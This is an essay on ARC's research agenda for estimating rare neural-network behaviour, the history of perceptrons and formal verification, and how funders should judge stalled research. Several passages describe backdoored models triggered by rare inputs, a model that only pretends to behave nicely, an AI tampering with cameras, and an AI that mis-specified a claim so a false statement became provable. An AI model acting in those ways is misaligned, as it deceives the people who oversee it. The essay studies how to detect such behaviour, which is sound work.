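Paul Christiano, who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its researchers also want a theory, but theirs is about neural networks, the systems that AI companies build, so they do not have to connect an idealized agent to a real machine as agent foundations researchers do. They rely instead on the bridging claim that methods developed for tiny or random networks will extend to large trained ones.

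ARC's main concern is behavior too rare for tests to catch. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who run it on ordinary inputs would see nothing wrong. ARC's researchers hope to use a network's internal structure to calculate how likely such behavior is, and then train the network to make it less likely.

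### Arguments weaker than proof

Number theory has a simple example of the kind of calculation they want. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Here is how to estimate the number of pairs below one million without listing them:

1. Near a number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14.
2. Assume that whether *n* is prime has no bearing on whether *n* + 2 is. Then about one number in 190 near a million starts a pair. Adding up the chances for all smaller numbers gives about 6,250 pairs.
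3. Correct for known connections. If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the chance of a pair. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance by a quarter, because both numbers escape it in one case out of three, not in four out of nine as step 2 assumed.
4. The same correction for 5, 7 and all larger primes brings the estimate to about 8,250.

The actual number is 8,169. The estimate also grows without limit as the range gets longer, which is a good reason to believe there are infinitely many twin primes. This is not a proof, because an unnoticed connection could change the answer.

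ARC calls reasoning of this kind a heuristic argument. The reasoner assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments, and an estimator that would take any quantity and an argument about it and return a numerical estimate of that quantity. Arguments about a large network could be as long as the network itself and unreadable to people, because only a program would have to use them.

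The plan assumes what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Most famous theorems and conjectures that ARC's researchers examined seemed to fit, but the Hadamard conjecture did not. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, yet ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. They were therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation.

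### Two setbacks

ARC published its first attempt at the formal language in 2022. In 2024 its researchers considered requiring an estimator to be accurate, meaning roughly that its errors average out to zero over a family of problems. They tried to construct accurate estimators for two kinds of problem and ran into barriers with both. By early 2025 they had made the general language a low priority, though they still hoped to return to it. The failure was not surprising, since mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating a formal language for them, but ARC had made that language central to its plan.

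A second setback came from an experiment in which Hilton's team estimated how often language models with one to four layers would rank a particular unlikely word first. They ran the models on about four billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only enough computing power for about 65,000 runs. With that few runs, plain sampling would usually miss a word that ranked first once in a million inputs.

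The method inspired by ARC's theory fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it to estimate the probability of the rare word. The rival method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the word likely and then corrected for having oversampled them. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, but importance sampling was the more accurate of the two in this first direct comparison between ARC's idea and a method that made no use of the theory. Importance sampling needs a search that can find the triggering inputs, though, and any search might fail if the model waits for a signal nobody can forge. The experiment did not test this weakness.

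### An objection from inside

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had become very skeptical of the plan, and then published his reasons with ARC's support. His colleagues usually gave the plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He compared the team to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some laying bricks in Liverpool and others laying the road in New York.

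He worried most about deciding which facts need an explanation. The language model GPT-2 follows the word "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies outside the network: a man of that name became president, and the training text mentioned him often. An explanation of the network therefore has to accept the pairing as an unexplained regularity in the data. But someone could also accept, without explanation, that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, and would then miss a model that is only pretending. ARC needed a way to tell the two cases apart.

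At the time, ARC planned to have a search program build an explanation piece by piece within a fixed computing budget, guided by a score for how important each piece was. Matolcsi saw no way to define the score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that these facts are connected. By ordinary standards, the best explanation derives both from gravity. A search for this explanation could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model has not learned, before it got to anything deceptive.

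Explanations that refer to goals raised another difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because the employees are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Suppose an AI system is guarding a diamond, and its cameras show the diamond in place. A similar explanation would be that the system is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond. This explains the picture equally well whether the system is protecting the diamond or tampering with the cameras.

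Another ARC researcher replied that a framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would be useful for something, even if the plans for using it changed. After talking with others, the researcher conceded that any realistic use would have to address the question of brute regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

Matolcsi thought that the goal was extremely ambitious and that ARC had close to nothing, but most of his objections were not arguments that the goal was impossible. He also said he would change his mind if a single method explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

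### The matching sampling principle

During 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging a method by whether it estimates a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Anyone can run that comparison, so ARC no longer has to settle what makes an explanation good before testing whether one works.

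In their main example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only watched for catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to expect to see one. With knowledge of the three conditions and their independence, they could estimate each probability from about a million trials and multiply the results, using about 3 million trials in total. At a million trials per second, the first method would take about 32,000 years and the second about 3 seconds.

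The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose a hidden trigger, present in one input in a billion, makes all three hold at once. Each condition still holds about once in a million inputs, and 3 million trials would almost certainly not include the trigger. But the true probability of catastrophe is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. A useful explanation has to include such connections between the conditions.

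The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every type of network there is an estimator that can do this. The estimator receives the network, an explanation of limited length (at most proportional to the number of the network's parameters) and a tolerance *ε*. It must meet three requirements:

- Its running time is at most proportional to the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*² times.
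- Its average squared error is at most *ε*² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with that many runs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

With *ε* = 0.01, the estimator may take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network answers yes or no about equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the estimator's typical error must be at most 0.01 × √0.25 = 0.005.

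An early version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the right answer. *Competing with sampling* closes it by requiring the estimator to answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. An explanation of limited length cannot list the answers to every question that might be chosen.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a network's yes-or-no answer depends on ten bits of its input, and it happens to answer yes for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it does slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

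The weak point is the word "mechanistic". Suppose there is a rough argument that a network almost always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. The estimate from sampling is that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate includes those hundred results but still assumes 0 for all other inputs, unless there is an explanation for why they should behave like the first hundred. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gives a similar rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, but he admits that ARC has no clear definition. As with "finitary" in Hilbert's program, nobody can prove that some network has no mechanistic method until somebody defines the term.

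### Results on random networks

ARC's first successes under the new standard came on problems without neural networks, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. In May 2026 it published a result on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which numbers pass through successive layers of units. The networks had random weights, as they do before training starts.

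ARC's method follows a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, some units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs to such a unit follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.4, which we can calculate without running the network. The method calculates this average for every unit and tracks how the units vary together, including relations among three or more of them. It then uses these figures to calculate the same figures for the next layer.

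For a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while ARC's best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as *N* random trials. These results clearly improve on the 2024 experiment, although the networks were simpler.

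The method's advantage over sampling is in arithmetic operations. On real hardware it was often slower, because ARC had made no serious effort to optimize it. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. The greatest limitation is that the result applies to random networks, which have learned nothing and so cannot be deceptive. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

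### The public challenge

In late May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better, starting with a warm-up round. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of every unit in the last layer within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

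The first prize round used networks of 32 layers with 256 units each, eight times as deep as those in ARC's main demonstration. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The likely reason, given in one contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, is that errors in the calculated averages accumulate from layer to layer. The advantage of one version of ARC's method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32.

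One of the stronger published entries, skye_nygaard's (2026) *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread ones and reported a score 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling. The method still relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. The leaders of the public ranking had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than this entry's, but they published nothing. They may have found a better technique or fitted the reference values used for grading. The organizers said in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that they would award the prizes based on newly generated networks, which should show which they did.

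For the second round, which closed on October 17, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, saying this would make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change was reasonable if the aim was to collect ideas for improving those methods, but it made the second round a weaker test of ARC's prediction. If researchers changed the task whenever their method lost, their program would be starting to degenerate in Lakatos's sense. One openly announced change is not enough to show that this is happening here, and ARC had already written that its methods broke down as networks got deeper.

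### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the two bets behind the plan. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. If so, whenever training can produce a behavior, a similar process running alongside it should be able to produce the explanation.

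Christiano also answered Matolcsi directly. In 2025 ARC was willing to treat some facts about computation as brute regularities, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. On this view, ARC should be able to calculate how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing games. He accepts brute regularities only in data from the outside world, so if ARC cannot explain a chess program, it can no longer reply that some facts have no explanation.

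ARC has also dropped the search program with its limited budget. It now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers everything the network has learned. When somebody asks about an unimportant detail, the estimator works it out by using more computation. Christiano would accept the simplest facts that account for data from the outside world, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves nicely would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

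These answers are clearer than what ARC had in 2025. Christiano called them "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", which he thought would help ARC either succeed or fail faster. He conceded that the changes also make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC has not tested the answer about outside data, and Christiano is content to leave it until the method works on purely computational systems. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss the update.

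One of ARC's conjectures has already turned out to be false. As a sampler runs more trials, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture holds for several problems, including random logical formulas, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample and the disproof.

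The disproof is compatible with the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling. But it undermines a stronger belief that Christiano had attributed to ARC, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. It also supports his claim about falsifiability. The 2025 arguments over brute regularities had no such clear result because neither side had stated anything precise enough to disprove.

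### Progress or retreat?

ARC set out to explain trained networks but has succeeded with random ones, which looks like a retreat to an easier problem. As with the logicists, one can judge whether it is a retreat by checking which simplifying assumptions later work has removed.

| Assumption | Progress on removing it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The weights are random | Partial results for networks with two layers, of which only the second is trained |
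| The network is wide and not very deep | Unsolved when depth grows in proportion to width |
| The inputs follow a known bell curve | Solved in simple cases, such as a curve whose mean is unknown |
| Someone has defined mathematically what counts as a bad output | Very little recent work |

All four assumptions are still in place for any network that matters to safety, but the matching sampling principle is only about a year old, and the logicists had fifteen years. ARC's researchers also credit the new standard with leading them to the details that made their method accurate. They invented the basic method in 2022 but improved it only after they started trying to beat sampling. So the restatement improved how ARC works and produced better mathematics, but it is still unknown whether it brought ARC closer to explaining trained networks.

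Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator, and he writes that continued failure there "will be a huge red flag". He also could not explain how ARC would detect that a model was producing good results for the wrong reasons, which was one of the two main uses ARC had planned for its explanations.

The next evidence should come from AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of these networks has only 432 parameters. In the discussion of his return, Christiano said that explaining the networks would be a huge milestone and that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest. He thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

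The restatement will have been progress if one automatic method beats sampling on several of these networks, uses no more compute than training them did, and keeps its advantage as the networks get larger. That would also satisfy Matolcsi's condition. It will have been a retreat if ARC's new results are still about random networks, if researchers have to write each explanation by hand, or if the compute needed to find explanations grows faster than the compute needed for training.

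A planted trigger would test the original purpose more directly. Someone outside ARC could train a small network to misbehave only when it sees a pattern that occurs in one random input in a billion. They would give ARC the network and a record of its training without revealing the pattern. A few million random trials would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If ARC's method estimated the probability of misbehavior at about 10⁻⁹, it would have found a danger that sampling missed. An estimate near 10⁻¹⁸ would mean it had treated connected events as independent.

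## Programs written off too early

By 1970, neural network research showed most of the warning signs from the earlier cases. Results had fallen short of the promises, a simplifying assumption had stayed in place for a decade, and researchers were leaving. Formal software verification looked almost as unpromising for thirty years after 1979. Both programs later succeeded, so they show which signs can mislead.

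### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single-layer perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights classifies all the examples correctly, his training rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections (Olazaran, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991).

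For some tasks, no such setting exists. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*:

| First input | Second input | Required output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The first inequality means *θ* is not negative, so 2*θ* is at least *θ*. Therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *θ*, which contradicts the fourth inequality.

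Adding one neuron between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden neuron has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output neuron. The output neuron has a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1 for each input. It fires when one input is on, because its total is 1, but not when both are on, because the total is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins described it in a review of the field, but they lacked a good rule for training hidden units. When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of its hidden units is at fault. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on the problem for years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". They moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, where their single-layer method worked well.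 A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and went on to build the robot Shakey.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied machines in which a first layer of fixed units processes an image and a single trained layer combines the results. They limited how much of the image each fixed unit could take as input, since a unit that took in the whole image could compute the answer by itself.

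In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its units sees every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit has to see more and more points as the image grows. If each unit sees only a small circle, no single-layer perceptron can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

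The proof of that last result uses the exclusive-or argument again. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No unit takes input from both ends, so the left change always adds the same amount *a* to the total, and the right change always adds *b*. Let *s* be the original total minus the threshold. For the perceptron to be correct, it must have *s* ≤ 0, *s* + *a* > 0, *s* + *b* > 0 and *s* + *a* + *b* ≤ 0. Adding the second and third inequalities gives 2*s* + *a* + *b* > 0, and since *s* is not positive, *s* + *a* + *b* must be greater than 0, which contradicts the fourth.

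Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with several trained layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Papert later acknowledged that some hostility had gone into the work, and that both of them considered neural networks a waste of research money. These attitudes are a reason to give the conjecture less weight, but not to doubt the theorems, which anyone can check.

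David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. That reply helps only if the aim is to imitate human perception. His better reply was that Rosenblatt's side had always seen the single-layer machine as a first step, while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished product. Their theorems therefore counted against the whole program only if deeper networks had the same limits. Logicians spent about three years closing a similar gap between a theorem and the goal of Hilbert's program, but nobody showed that deeper networks shared the single-layer machine's limits.

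### How the verdict hardened

Much of the money was gone before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main source of funds, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before then. A change to the 1970 defense budget then limited Pentagon funding to research with direct military relevance, and Rosenblatt lost most of his remaining support. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

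According to Olazaran, people came to read the theorems about single-layer machines as proof that the whole approach was worthless. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for their own. But they had no serious rival partly because the main one had lost its funding and most of its researchers. Olazaran attributes the official version of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources.

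Olazaran, a sociologist, explains the outcome by alliances and persuasion, and he denies that either side was technically superior at the time. His account underrates Widrow's failure. A capable group had worked on the right problem without solving it, which was good evidence that the program had stalled. The mistake was to treat that failure as good evidence that the program was a dead end.

The loss of funding was mostly unrelated to the Lighthill report, which is often blamed for it as well. James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1973. He complained that methods that worked on toy problems broke down on larger ones because the number of combinations to search grew explosively. He gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI, and thought they could succeed if they stayed close to psychology and neurobiology.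 According to Olazaran, the British cuts that followed fell mainly on robotics. American robotics lost money too, including the Shakey project, whose builders had left neural networks only a few years before.

### What had been missing

The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. The method replaces each neuron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in any weight slightly changes the final output. It then works backward from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

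Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 raises a hidden unit's output by 0.002, and the final output rises three times as much as the hidden unit's. The final output then rises by 0.006. The training program raises the weight a little if the final output was too low and lowers it if the output was too high. A single backward pass calculates the effect of every weight in the network on the final output. With abrupt thresholds, a small change in a weight usually has no effect, so the training program can't tell which way to adjust it.

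In 1967, before the idea was written off, Shun'ichi Amari proposed training multilayer networks with a method similar to backpropagation. According to *Historical Context and Timeline*, the work appeared in Japanese and remained largely unknown in the West. Researchers in the 1960s also asked for too much, because they wanted a training rule with a guarantee like the one Rosenblatt had proved for a single layer. Backpropagation has no such guarantee and can settle on poor weights, but in practice it usually works well enough.

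Even with a training method, neural networks needed far more data and computing power to beat other methods at recognizing ordinary photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained a network on 1.2 million labeled images for five to six days, using two graphics processors made for video games. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

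Rosenblatt could not have bought any of this in 1965. Marshall Yovits, who had handled his funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time. Refusing to pay for one was therefore reasonable, even in hindsight. Letting work on training rules almost disappear was the serious mistake, since that work needed only a few salaries.

A reviewer examining the assumptions of Rosenblatt's program in 1970 would have correctly found that it still depended on a single trained layer. The reviewer could also have found reason for hope in a list of fifteen open problems that Rosenblatt, whose opponents accused him of extravagant claims, had published in 1962. One of the problems was how to train the earlier layers efficiently, and progress resumed once people had a method for doing so. Lenat had also said what Cyc needed, but Cyc did not start learning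 when that need was met. Naming the missing piece in advance doesn't show that a program will recover, but it lets people check whether the piece helps once they have it.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that it could not work for large, real programs. Mathematicians believe a theorem, they wrote, because other mathematicians have read the proof, retold it, used it and looked for mistakes. Nobody would do this for proofs about software, because they are extremely long and dull. They added that real programs change constantly, that their specifications are nearly as complicated as the programs themselves, and that there is no reason to expect proofs about small programs to add up to a proof about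 a large one.

The proof checker, a small program that confirms every step, resolved the first point because nobody has to read the proof. But somebody still had to write the proof. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. So thirty years after the 1979 paper, one of its main reasons had failed, but its conclusion still held for nearly all software.

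In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. He argued that a language model's mistakes matter little here because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 widely used software libraries.

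The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

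The cost of the people who wrote the proofs had held verification back, and AI lowered that cost without making the proofs shorter. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of code, and a line of code usually becomes several instructions, so it has fewer lines of proof per instruction.

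But the new proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The project also avoided the hardest part of the 1979 argument, because it is obvious that a program should not crash.

For most other properties, somebody has to write the specification, and AI is less reliable at that. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the checker, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. Tolmach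 and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers believe that specifications need experts, but the figures come from academic researchers.

Anyone told that a program is "verified" should ask what the proof covers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) believes that AI has made verification mainstream, but is still not confident in a system just because someone has verified it.

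### Would cheap proofs restart alignment theory?

Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, is betting that alignment theory can recover in the same way. Its founders argue that AI can now run experiments and do serious mathematics. They point to the improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They also argue that theory makes this labor more useful, because automated researchers can pursue far more ideas than people can check, and even a rough proof filters out bad ideas better than another experiment does.

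Results from 2026 strongly support the claim about mathematics. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to produce one. Claude wrote its version in 11 days, largely on its own, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. An OpenAI model also settled a question in alignment theory by disproving ARC's conjecture about squared errors.

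The main objection is that choosing what to prove is harder than proving it. Resolution's founders raise it themselves, writing that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that today's AI has less of the judgment needed than the best human researchers. They write that some mistakes will be very hard to catch because no checker can test a researcher's judgment. For a detailed discussion of how automated research could go wrong, they refer to Bowkis and colleagues (2026), *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

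Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A reader can understand this in a minute and leave the 13 million lines to the computer. But a theorem that an AI system is safe would need definitions of the system, the world it acts in and "safe", and the checker would accept the proof even if one of those definitions was wrong. If a definition assumed something that no real system satisfies, the theorem would be as worthless as the one about 3ˣ.

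Experiments on automated alignment research do not settle the matter. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Choosing definitions requires that kind of research.

Whether automated theorem proving would help therefore depends on the problem. ARC has stated its matching sampling principle precisely for several kinds of network, though the word "mechanistic" still lacks a definition. Demski and his colleagues want to prove their theorems about self-trust from weaker assumptions. Kosoy claims that two mathematical results would settle all seven of Dai's problems. A system that proves theorems could work on any of these. But in the five-and-ten problem, researchers haven't agreed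 on a criterion for what would happen if an agent took the other bill, so they can't yet specify what a machine should prove.

AI could help researchers find a criterion. Testing a definition mostly means working out its consequences and looking for absurd ones, as Hanks and McDermott did by hand when they found that the logicists' axioms allowed a gun to unload itself. If an AI system could work out the consequences in an afternoon, researchers could test hundreds of definitions instead of a few. This is the most promising version of Resolution's plan because it uses AI for what it does well. People would still have to recognize which consequences are absurd and check each formal statement to make sure the system had not changed the question.

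### The programs nobody remembers

These two recoveries do not show that stalled programs usually recover. People still tell the story of neural networks because they came back, but historians rarely write about most programs that failed for good. Suppose 200 programs stall and 10 of them recover. If historians write about 9 of the recoveries and 10 of the failures, a reader will conclude that nearly half of stalled programs recover, when only 5% do.

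Denicoff had seen more forgotten programs than most people. He told Olazaran that a funding program makes 80 or 90% of its progress within the first few years, and that he had often heard researchers ask for "one more year" and one more million dollars. His figure was an impression, and he kept no public list of the projects he had turned down. A funder who stopped supporting programs after the first few years could have been right about nearly all of them and still been wrong about neural networks.

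The recoveries were also slow. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 paper on backpropagation, and another 26 before the ImageNet result. In verification, 47 years passed between the 1979 critique and the proofs for 123 libraries. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they are not confident that automated research will work in time.

Someone who defends a stalled program by pointing to neural networks should therefore be able to say which constraint caused the stall and whether it can lift before the results are needed. Neural networks lacked a training method, data and computing power, and verification lacked affordable labor. If alignment theory mainly lacks people who can prove theorems, its constraint is already lifting. If it lacks the right definitions, as the central question of decision theory does, making theorems easier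 to prove will help only as far as it helps researchers find those definitions.

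## Deciding when to stop, shrink or redirect a program

Research leaders and funders have to decide how to use a program's people and money next year. They can usually do this without settling whether the program was a good idea. Money already spent can't be recovered, so it is no reason to continue. The program's past matters only as evidence about what another year would produce.

People deciding whether to continue a program should compare one more year of it with the best other use of the same researchers. Past results are not enough to settle this, because a program with ten good years behind it may have little left to do, and one that has struggled for ten years may have just gained the tool it lacked, as neural network research did with backpropagation in 1986.

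### More choices than yes or no

Leaders and funders have at least five options, and they can combine some of them:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Recent work has brought the goal closer, and the people have no better use | Nobody checks again |
| Keep a small team | A known obstacle blocks progress but may lift | The team carries on after the obstacle has gone, with no better results |
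| Extract the usable parts | Some methods work outside the program | People count by-products as progress toward the goal |
| Restate the goal | A narrower or more precise goal still serves the original purpose | The new goal is merely easier |
| Stop | The goal is impossible, the deadline will come first, or others will reach the goal anyway | Knowledge disappears with the people |

Keeping a small team usually costs less than people assume when they argue about it. Suppose a program with 20 researchers costs $6 million a year. Three of them cost $900,000 a year, so the money for one more year at full size would fund three people for more than six years. If nobody knows when an obstacle will go away, funding the small team is usually the better choice, because someone who understands the problem will still be there when it does.

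### What a missed milestone shows

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is sound, meaning that its methods can reach its goal. The researchers set a milestone for each year, and an unsound program would have a 5% chance of reaching each one. The program then misses its milestone three years in a row.

A sound program with a 30% chance of reaching each milestone would miss three in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, while an unsound program with a 5% chance would do so with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. After three misses, the funder's estimate that the program is sound therefore falls from 50% to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.857), or about 29%.

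If a sound program would reach the milestone 70% of the time, it would miss three in a row with probability only 0.3³ = 0.027. The estimated probability that the program is sound then falls to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.857), or about 3%. A funder using the 30% milestone would need to see eleven straight misses to reach the same estimate. Choosing a better milestone therefore matters more than being patient, because it saves eight years of waiting.

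Publishing a paper is a poor milestone because unsound programs publish too. If a sound program publishes in 95% of years and an unsound one in 90%, three straight years of papers raise the probability that a program is sound from 50% to only about 54%. A formal program needs a milestone that depends on its bridging claim, such as using a theorem to predict something about a small trained network.

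The 3% figure also depends on the funder knowing how hard the milestone is. Suppose the funder thinks a sound program's yearly chance of success is equally likely to be 70% or 10%. The probability that it misses three years in a row is then the average of 0.027 and 0.729, which is 0.378, and the estimate falls only to about 31%. Defenders of a struggling program often say that the milestone turned out to be harder than anyone expected, and this excuse works because it makes the misses much weaker evidence against the program.

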